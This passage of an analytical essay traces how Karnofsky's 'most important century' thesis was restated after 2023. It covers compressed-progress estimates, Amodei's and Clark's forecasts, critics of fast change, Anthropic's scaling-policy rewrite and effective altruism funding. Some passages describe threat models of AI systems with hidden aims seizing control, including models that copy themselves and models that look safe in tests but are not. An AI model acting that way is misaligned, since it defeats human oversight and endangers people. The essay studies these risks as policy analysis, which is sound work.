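None of this commits him to the claim in Karnofsky's title, since he still expects later centuries to settle most of what is uncertain about the future's value. He also still treats the arrival of AI and people's ability to influence it as separate questions. In January 2026 Forethought published "Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage", an essay he wrote with Mia Taylor.

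## How the thesis has been restated since 2023

Newer versions of Karnofsky's thesis keep its central idea, that AI able to do research could make a seemingly distant future arrive very soon. They place less emphasis on expansion across the galaxy and more on what could go wrong within a few years, and most no longer rank this century against all others.

### Karnofsky's follow-ups

Karnofsky's guide to his AI writing on Cold Takes lists the essays he added after the series, mainly in 2022 and 2023. They concentrate on one risk of the transition, that AI systems with aims of their own take control. *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to do this, only the ability to copy itself until it outnumbered people. In the original series, this ability to copy was the source of explosive growth. In other essays, Karnofsky argues that companies might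 race ahead despite good intentions and plenty of warning signs, and that dangerous aims could be very hard to detect.

The guide also has a shorter horizon. Karnofsky writes that extreme outcomes are likely enough to take seriously "within the century (or even within the decade)", though they might be far off.

In August 2025 the podcaster Spencer Greenberg interviewed Karnofsky. According to a summary of the episode, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), Karnofsky still argued that present growth is abnormal and can't last 10,000 years. But the threshold he stressed had changed from PASTA to AI that can do the work of the best human AI research teams. He guessed that superintelligence would follow 6 to 12 months after that.

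That threshold is easier to reach than PASTA, because AI research is a single field and people do most of it on computers. The argument then needs a further step, from AI that is very good at improving AI to AI that can do the rest of science and engineering. Karnofsky also described "success without dignity", in which things turn out well even though society's response is pathetic.

### A century of progress in ten years

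In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most careful case for thinking in terms of decades rather than the whole century. They argue that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. People wouldn't think any faster, so they also suggest imagining the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

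"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. At a given level of ability, AI models become roughly ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly that rate.

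They then use the standard equation for producing ideas to ask how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take. They set m at 3/4 and 1 − f at 2.4, and the ratio of the two gives returns to research of about 0.31.

- To make progress ten times faster at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21.5.
- To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.
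- Together that is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times today's effort.

In the conservative scenario, training runs no longer get bigger and AI never sets off a feedback loop by improving its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the effort required tenfold, this growth supplies far more than the argument needs.

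This mechanism differs from Karnofsky's. With returns of 0.31, a feedback loop through research alone would fade out. In the conservative scenario, progress is fast because MacAskill and Moorhouse project the growth of AI labour from current trends, so it would slow again when those trends ended. A century of progress in a decade is also less than explosive growth. At the 1.25% a year they assume for normal times, productivity rises about 3.5-fold in a century. Achieving the same rise in ten years would take productivity growth of about 13% a year, and output would grow somewhat faster if investment kept up. They think much faster growth is possible, especially if robots can build factories and more robots.

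The calculation's weakest assumption is about how thinking combines with laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which thinking counts for 70% of research and enough of it can make up for any shortage of physical work. Ten million times as much thinking then raises total research effort about 80,000-fold. If thinking is a poor substitute for laboratory work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited thinking raises effort only 3.3-fold unless laboratory work also increases. The decade would then produce about 20 years of progress.

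They reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly even if others lagged, and that AI could design much better experiments and reanalyse old data. This is a good reason to expect very fast progress in some fields, but a weaker reason to expect it in medicine or energy. They concede in a footnote, crediting Trammell, that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear if researchers can't usefully divide up the work.

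MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper treats space settlement, digital minds and lock-in as problems that fast progress would bring forward, not as steps in the argument. It calls such problems "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and an ideal civilization. Many periods could contain several grand challenges, so the argument doesn't require showing that ours is the most important. The definition also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades.

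Concentration of power now gets much more attention than it did in 2021. One reason is that when growth accelerates, a fixed head start in time becomes a larger and larger lead in relative size. In one paper's toy example, two economies follow the same growth path, but one is a period ahead. In one period, the leader goes from 20 times the follower's size to about 150 times its size.

### Amodei and Clark

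The argument of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) resembles Carl Sagan's idea of a "time of perils", with AI as the main peril. The title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei cites the steady improvement of AI as companies use more computing power as evidence, rather than the history of economic growth.

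Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him imagining 50 million such geniuses in about 2027. His definition depends on the system's abilities, and he allows that the physical world may slow it down. Karnofsky defined PASTA by the work it gets done, so powerful AI could arrive well before PASTA.

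Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was likely if existing trends lasted "a year or two longer". He also warned of a "surprise seizure of power" by whoever controls such systems, and of an economy stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality. By September he was warning that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

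Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the singularity had already begun. By this he meant a period in which AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. In the text of the lecture (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*), he cites proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These examples are evidence that AI can contribute at the frontier of science, but Clark is still forecasting when he says that science as a whole will speed up "in the coming years".

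Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but adds that AI able to build its successors is not here yet and is "not inevitable". METR roughly estimated that Anthropic's progress was only about twice as fast as before, so much of the extra code evidently doesn't speed it up.

Clark also thinks the world, which has about ten million researchers, could one day have a billion virtual ones, according to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on a Chinese news site. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would bring nearly 80 years of progress in a decade if thinking were the only limit on research.

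Clark chose to focus on benefits in the lecture. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that, on a panel the day before, Clark had compared AI development to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and said that companies could not be the only ones making the decisions.

### The premises compared

| Premise | Karnofsky's series, 2021 | Main emphasis in 2025 and 2026 |
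|---|---|---|
| Settling the galaxy | Sets the stakes and makes dramatic change easier to believe | One of many problems that AI could bring forward |
| Abnormal growth | A long record of acceleration, and a limit on future growth | Recent trends in AI, though Karnofsky still uses the growth limit |
| Automated research | AI that does nearly all of science and engineering | AI that improves AI, and then the other sciences |
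| Lasting results | Digital people and controlled virtual environments | Loyal AI armies, seizures of power and loss of control |
| Timing | About two in three by 2100 | Possibly within a few years |
| Influence | A call to vigilance | Specific proposals for companies and governments |

Most of the ideas that have become less prominent since 2023, including digital people and the long history of growth, were not essential to the original argument. The prospect of settling the galaxy is a bigger loss, because it was Karnofsky's reason for thinking that this century might matter more than any later one, and nothing in the newer arguments replaces it.

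The horizon has shortened for two reasons. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to bring any date forward. The milestone has also become easier, moving from AI that does all research (PASTA) to AI that does AI research, or AI that does what a brilliant person could do at a computer. Someone who expected PASTA in 2060 could therefore accept Amodei's dates for powerful AI without changing that forecast.

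### What the authors' jobs imply

Karnofsky, Amodei and Clark all work for Anthropic, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) estimates Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper for Forethought, which is not an AI company. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the one company publicly worrying about a race it is helping to lead.

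People with such interests may overstate how powerful their product is and how soon it will arrive, but they also see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know things that outsiders don't. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think that the warnings may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Some warnings also come from people who gave up their jobs. Franzen mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher and former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

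The bigger problem is counting the same opinion several times. Karnofsky credited Dario Amodei with shaping the original series, so similar essays by the two of them and a third colleague are not three independent confirmations. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation is more useful as evidence because readers can change its assumptions and see how the result changes.

### AI as a normal technology

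The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, as they think both utopian and catastrophic forecasts do.

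In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, and set out its outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that delay its effects. They think many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing professions and rules, in their view, take only the bottlenecks seriously. STABL aims to take both seriously. If clinical trials would delay new drugs, for example, it would ask how to make the trials faster.

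Kapoor and colleagues dispute two steps in the argument for fast change, one of which is the inference that AI that succeeds at tasks a computer can check will also succeed at open-ended research. They report that in their first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They don't rule out that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to repeat the test with better models. A run of accepted papers would weaken this objection considerably.

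The other is the step from faster research to a faster-changing society, where they expect people and organisations to set the pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) contrasts Clark's lecture with a note by International Monetary Fund staff, who likewise expect infrastructure and adoption to shape the economic gains.

Some proponents of the thesis do discuss bottlenecks. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators, and predicts that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect institutions to be slow, which they consider dangerous because technology would change faster than anyone could govern it.

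Whether slow institutions protect people depends on the technology. A drug helps nobody until regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it, but a cyberattack or a coup using drones that obey the plotters can succeed without such cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues therefore have a stronger case for doubting a rapid rise in living standards than for doubting a sudden loss of control over AI or seizure of power, which are the dangers that newer versions of the thesis emphasise.

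### Whether "this decade" is a stronger claim

The newer claims about "this decade" concern a different event from the older claims about "this century". If they concerned the same event, the decade claim would be stronger, since anything that happens by 2036 also happens by 2100. MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten years begin soon after AI matches human research effort, whenever that is. They think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within years, but their claim about speed would be just as true if it did so in 2060 and the burst of progress ended in 2070. Amodei gives a date for a capability, and what follows from that capability is a separate question.

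Neither claim implies that our time is the most important ever. A decade might end with the technology otherwise expected in 2125 and still leave every major political question open, and the next decade might matter more. Saying "this decade" instead of "this century" is bolder about timing but claims less about importance, and it is much easier to test. If 2036 comes without AI that can run its own research, Amodei's forecast will have failed, while Karnofsky's estimate of a two-in-three chance by 2100 will need only a modest reduction. If such AI arrives in 2028, Amodei will have been right about the date, but nobody will yet know whether any of the changes it causes are permanent.

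## What follows in practice if the argument is right

Suppose the argument is right, and this century could settle the future of the galaxy. It doesn't follow that any particular action is worth taking. That depends on how much is at stake, on how likely the action is to change the outcome, and on whether the change would be an improvement. A simple way to combine these is

expected value = V × d × (2p − 1)

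V is the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one, d is the chance that the action changes which outcome occurs, and p is the chance that such a change is for the better. The bracket is 1 for an action that can only help, 0 for one that is equally likely to help or harm, and −1 for one that can only harm.

Suppose 10 billion lives are at stake and a project has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing the outcome, so V × d is 1,000 lives. The same money spent on bed nets would save 100 people with certainty.

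| Chance that the change is for the better (p) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 100 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −200 |

The project saves more lives on average than the bed nets only if p is above 55%. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, the threshold would fall to 50.005%. Even then, a faint hunch would not justify acting, because nobody can tell 50.005% from 49.995%, and at 49.995% the project would lose 100 lives on average.

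Finding out whether an action would help or do harm can be worth more than taking it. With p at 50% and the original stakes, going ahead without knowing saves no lives on average. But someone who could first learn for certain whether the project would help, and drop it if not, could expect to save 500 lives.

### The call to vigilance

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of his 2021 series, Karnofsky explains that he couldn't finish by telling readers what to do, as writers on neglected problems usually do, because he thought it was unclear whether most of the available actions would help or harm. He describes his mood as a mix of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and contrasts it with the excitement of someone who has spotted a billion-dollar company.

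So he asks readers to take whatever actions seem good on almost any view, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. Otherwise, he wants them to get into a better position to act later by learning about AI and national security, moving their careers closer to these subjects and meeting other people who take them seriously. He also asked them to fill in a form so that he could find them when a suitable job came up.

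Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* lists the actions he considered robustly helpful: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, making governments and societies "nicer", and building a community of people who share his concerns. He doubted that money alone could do much. He thought even $1 trillion sent to the right place would leave reason to worry, because so few people had worked out what to spend it on.

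### Caution and competition

In the same post, Karnofsky explains why it is so hard to judge whether an action will help or harm. He describes two "frames" for the problem.

In the caution frame, the main danger is that people develop something like PASTA too fast. Karnofsky ranks the possible transitions from worst to best, starting with misaligned AI. Next comes "adversarial technological maturity", in which rival countries with advanced technology race to multiply and expand, or fight, because each fears that another will entrench itself permanently. A negotiated division of power would be better, and the best outcome would be enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while people decide what they want. Someone who accepts this ranking will want more trust between the great powers, less money for AI research, and AI companies that think hard before they publish or scale up.

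The competition frame is about who develops PASTA first. The government of the first country to develop it, or the people who run the leading company, may make most of the decisions that matter. This is a reason to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or in companies whose leaders seem wise.

The two frames can recommend opposite things. Suppose a country could hurry its AI programme. Doing so would raise the chance that the better of two governments leads from 50% to 60%, but would also raise the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI from 20% to 25%. Score a takeover as 0, leadership by the better government as 1, and leadership by the worse one as w. Then the expected scores are

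- without hurrying: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5w) = 0.4 + 0.4w
- with hurrying: 0.75 × (0.6 + 0.4w) = 0.45 + 0.3w

Hurrying is right if w is below one half and wrong if it is above. Two people could agree on every probability and still want opposite policies because one thinks worse of the rival government.

Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames but feared that people would overrate competition because they enjoy helping the good guys win, are too sure who the good guys are (in the example, this means setting w too low), and find that building AI quickly is exciting and pays well. The value of caution also depends on how hard alignment is, which people disagreed about. He cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

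### Advice from 2023 and 2024

Karnofsky became more specific in a set of posts in early 2023. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* recommends full-time work above all, since people are usually much better at their jobs than at anything else they do. The list includes safety research, information security, government, forecasting and some other roles at AI companies. He thought it better for people to build skills elsewhere than to take one of these jobs for which they were only a mediocre fit.

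*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* warns that talking about AI can backfire. People may hear that AI will be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so they may respond by trying to make sure the right people build it first. Karnofsky says he had seen this happen in several significant cases. He therefore wanted people to explain how an AI could turn against its makers, and why an AI that looks safe in tests might not be.

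*What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* recommends that companies put more into alignment research and security than profit would justify, release fewer flashy demonstrations, and adopt legal structures that let directors put the public before shareholders. It also recommends that they discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models.

Karnofsky asked less of governments because he thought they find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he advises them to avoid premature action, hire people who understand the risks, fund alignment research, and gather intelligence on how advanced other countries' AI is. That intelligence could prevent a race against a rival that isn't close.

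In January 2024, Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that it was no longer so hard to point to concrete openings. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he wanted someone to take on.

### Commitments to act at a set capability

Karnofsky's most detailed proposal is the if-then commitment, which he helped METR develop in 2023 and explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they aren't. He calls X a tripwire, and he wrote again about which tripwires to choose in December 2024 (Karnofsky, 2024).

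His main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be a better than 10% chance of success for a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months. A company with such a model could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get this help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

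The promise is attractive because people can agree on it even if they disagree about timing. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. The promise also avoids some of the doubt about whether acting would help or harm, because nobody has to slow down until there is evidence of danger. But Karnofsky warned in the same paper that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that governments would eventually have to enforce them.

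Part of this has worked. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, that 11 other companies have followed, and that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the protections it had promised to keep its models from helping with weapons, including software that screens requests and answers. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this way without the policy.

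The tripwires worked badly. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of the policy describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it had no convincing evidence that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade many of them.

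Later thresholds raised a harder problem because the old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its models from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years, and he didn't think the company should pause while others went ahead. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the consequences of admitting it would be so burdensome.

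On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing protections, turned the most demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. In an April update, recorded in its changelog, the company clarified that it remains free to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same structure.

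Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. The old policy had always allowed for exceptions if competitors didn't take similar precautions, but many people had understood it as a firm promise. One critic in the LessWrong discussion recalled that Anthropic employees had told them to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise nobody would keep.

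Karnofsky has an obvious interest in this change, because it relieves his employer of a possibly ruinous obligation, but he had already written in 2023, before he joined, that such commitments should generally be non-binding. The record so far suggests that these policies can get a company to do expensive safety work that it can afford. It has not shown that a company will stop when stopping would mean falling behind its competitors, which is the case that matters most if Karnofsky's thesis is right.

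### Spending now or saving

Someone who isn't sure what to do could also wait. Philip Trammell has made a detailed case for patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away later. He argues that because most investors want their money fairly soon, those who wait earn a return, and a donor who cares equally about every generation should take advantage of this. MacAskill's point that later people will know more is another reason to wait.

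Let r be the yearly return on investments, c the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good, and x the chance each year that the opportunity disappears. Saving for another year is better if

(1 + r) × (1 − x) > 1 + c

If r is 5% and c is 2%, the two sides are equal when x is about 2.9%. Suppose the opportunity ends when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast gave an even chance of that by 2060, or about 1.8% a year if the chance is the same every year. That is below 2.9%, so it was a reason to save. The 2026 forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel give about the same rate. But an even chance within five years is about 13% a year, and Paul Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is also far above 2.9%. On forecasts like those, a donor should spend now.

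The answer also depends on the other numbers. A donor who holds shares in AI companies might earn much more than 5% in the years before transformative AI, and so have the most money when it matters most. But no amount of money can fit ten years of research into one. The cost of doing good can also fall. Karnofsky thought there was little worth funding in 2021 and plenty a few years later, so a donor who waited may have done well. That wait is much shorter than the decades or centuries patient philanthropists usually argue for, and anyone who takes the shortest forecasts seriously no longer has time to wait even a few years.

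### Cluelessness about the long run

It might be even harder than Karnofsky allows to tell whether an action will do good or harm. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change when everyone nearby gets home, and perhaps which children they conceive, one of whom might become a tyrant or cure a disease. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks we can usually ignore such effects, because we have no more reason to expect the tyrant than the cure. The harder case, she thinks, is an action with real reasons for and against it and no agreed way to weigh them. Starting a careful AI company, for example, might lead to safer AI, or it might speed up the race to build it.

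Benjamin Todd's reply, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, is to look for actions that are helpful, or at least roughly neutral, from many points of view, and then for the most neglected of them. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of robustly helpful actions, and it is sensible but limited. The first example of alignment research on Karnofsky's 2021 list was training AI systems to summarise text using human feedback. OpenAI later used the same kind of training to make ChatGPT, whose success brought in much of the money and haste that Karnofsky had hoped to avoid. Alignment research may still have been worth doing, but even the safest-looking item on the list had a large effect in the opposite direction.

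Short timelines make it a little easier to judge whether an action lowers the risk of an AI takeover. If the crucial events happen within ten years, people can check some of their predictions and correct course, which nobody can do for effects in the year 5000. But short timelines don't help people decide which values would be best to fix for a billion years, which is a reason to favor work that keeps options open over work that tries to settle the future.

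### A sense of destiny

People who believe they live at the most important time in history may feel entitled to take risks or break rules they would otherwise follow. They may also conclude that they, rather than their rivals, must build the decisive technology. Karnofsky saw this danger, and in his advice on jobs he warned against a "time to be a hero" attitude and recommended working at a sustainable pace. In a footnote to his post on spreading messages, he says he chose the word "century" partly because a long period would be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He also raised the risk of misaligned AI before discussing dates, and he accepted invitations to talk about the series but did not seek them.

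He admits one could argue that warnings about AI have done more harm than good by attracting investment. He disagrees because almost nobody would be working on the risks without the warnings. Both views are hard to test, since nobody can observe a world where the warnings were never given.

Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 shows how strongly competition influences even people who are aware of it. The company argues that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. That may well be true, but every company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. In 2021 Karnofsky hoped for enough coordination that the leading developers could take their time, but he now says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

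### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Much of this advice doesn't depend on the most important century hypothesis. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and that a $10 billion programme would cut that chance to 0.99%. The programme would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Rich countries routinely spend millions of dollars per life saved on road and workplace safety. A government could fund the programme without any view about humanity's future in the galaxy, although it would still have to be confident that the programme helps.

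On this view, calling this the most important century does more harm than good, because it invites the objections about destiny and improbability and adds nothing to the case for safety research. That is right about preventing extinction, but the claim matters more for other problems, such as who controls an army of loyal AI systems, what rights digital people have, or how countries divide up space, because these seem distant unless technology is about to advance very fast.

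Karnofsky's advice also draws most on the speed of change. In the Cold Takes guide to his AI writing, he argues for preparing for the stranger risks today because he doesn't think society can count on adapting as it goes when change is that fast. A reader could accept this based on the evidence about automated research and still doubt that anything decided this century will last for a billion years.

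## The essays' influence on effective altruism

Karnofsky wrote for people who want to improve the world, so any influence he had should be easiest to find among effective altruists. They give AI much more money and attention than they did in 2021, but the essays may have had little to do with the increase. Many effective altruists were turning to AI before he published the series, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over a year after it ended.

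### Effective altruists and AI before 2021

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews describes his first visit to Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, in 2015. He had written about effective altruism as a journalist and associated it mostly with bed nets and cage-free hens. To his surprise, most of the people he talked to wanted to discuss AI risk. Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and others discussed AI takeover on the main panel.

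Spending was rising too. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, more than four times an estimate of worldwide spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy made 107 AI grants between 2015 and 2021, and a 2022 analysis, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, found that its annual spending on them was growing by about $9 million a year.

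Ordinary members were also changing their priorities. In a 2019 survey published by Rethink Priorities, 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining effective altruism, and 54% of those, or nearly a quarter of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks.

Effective altruists also influenced Karnofsky. On the series' summary page, *Most Important Century*, he credits conversations with them, along with research by his organisation, Open Philanthropy, for convincing him that humanity faces huge risks and opportunities this century. Open Philanthropy was already making large grants because of that belief, so the essays can't have caused those grants, though they explained them.

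### Who read the series

New researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford read some of the posts in draft. 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky at length in 2021. LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, republished the series, and the forum's moderator introduced Karnofsky's outline as possibly "the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live at an exceptionally important time. Effective altruists later recommended the series to newcomers who wanted to understand the community's thinking on AI safety.

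The essays reached a wider audience through Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in October 2021. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Klein called the posts "real mind expanding stuff" but said he had a lot of trouble believing the wilder predictions. He also asked Karnofsky at length about choosing charities, and left those predictions for the end.

One listener who found the series through that episode later reviewed it on LessWrong. The listener had expected AI to be a long way off and only moderately important. After reading the posts, they thought AI would likely be transformative within a few decades, and they became an alignment researcher "in part because of these posts". They guessed that the series had also changed the careers of others in Klein's large audience.

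### What people in the field credit

In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the funder's staff, gives the results for 329 people. The table shows some of these results.

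| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Cold Takes | 5 | 2% |

Even those five may have had other posts in mind, since Karnofsky also wrote about other subjects on Cold Takes.

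The comparison is somewhat unfair to him. Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for many years. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the series was not complete until more than half of that period had passed. Most single influences also score low when people can name anything. In a similar survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020, before the series existed, about 62% of the factors people listed, such as a supportive family, were not specific people, organisations, writings or forums.

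The count also misses indirect influence. Someone who discovered the series through the 80,000 Hours interview might well have named 80,000 Hours instead, and the LessWrong reader might have named Klein. But Karnofsky's own organisation ran the survey and found some respondents through groups that recruit people into the field, which if anything should have made them more likely to remember his work.

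Several books appear in the longer accounts in the same article. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received Ord's *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard. But they mostly credit people who encouraged them, grants and training programmes with making the difference. Writing may get people interested even if they later credit other things for their careers.

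### Grants after 2021

Grants don't seem to have risen faster soon after the series appeared, which suggests that it didn't persuade funders to spend more. Extending the 2022 analysis's trend gives about $80 million in Open Philanthropy grants for 2023, while the total in the funding overview is about $46 million. The two sources may not cover exactly the same grants, and a single large grant covering several years can distort any one year's figure.

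The surge came later. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports what it has committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (helping people enter the field and work together):

- $168 million in 2024
- $351 million in 2025
- more than $1 billion in 2026, if it continues as planned

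It committed $352 million in August 2026. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as large as the total for 2024.

Few people in 2022 expected this much funding. The analysis of past grants projected $105 million for 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected about $70 million. The actual figure was three to five times as high, though part of the gap comes from the funder's broader definition. The Metaculus forecast dates from July 2022, when the series had been public for ten months. Anyone who credits the series with the surge has to explain why most of its effect was delayed.

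Open Philanthropy gives other reasons. Its *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) attributes its expanded work on catastrophic risks to changes in the wider environment. In a 2026 announcement, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking pointed to better AI, the spread of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI every day, and said that new donors were expected. The announcement does not mention the essays. This omission is only weak evidence against their influence, because the organisation had accepted their main conclusion before Karnofsky wrote them.

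### Cause rankings and 80,000 Hours

Surveys of effective altruists show a steadier change. Global poverty was clearly the leading cause in 2015. By 2019, AI risk had the third-highest average rating, behind global poverty and research on how to choose between causes, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Global poverty and AI risk had the two highest ratings in the 2022 survey, according to Jamie E and Moss (2024) in *EA Survey*. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found the two tied for first place; 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty.

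AI risk had been rising as a priority since the survey first included it, so one would expect a rise after 2021 even without the series. Pedersen and Moss suggest that COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and the boom and bust in the movement's funding affected how people ranked causes. They don't mention the essays, but they don't offer a specific explanation for AI risk's rise either.

In surveys of effective altruists, average agreement with longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Respondents were also mildly sceptical that most of the future's value will come from digital minds, although agreement had risen slightly. So the movement has become more concerned about AI without adopting much more of Karnofsky's view of the long-run future.

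80,000 Hours made the most visible change. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the charity announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It would keep its older material online but produce very little new material on other problems. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its ranking stayed the same.

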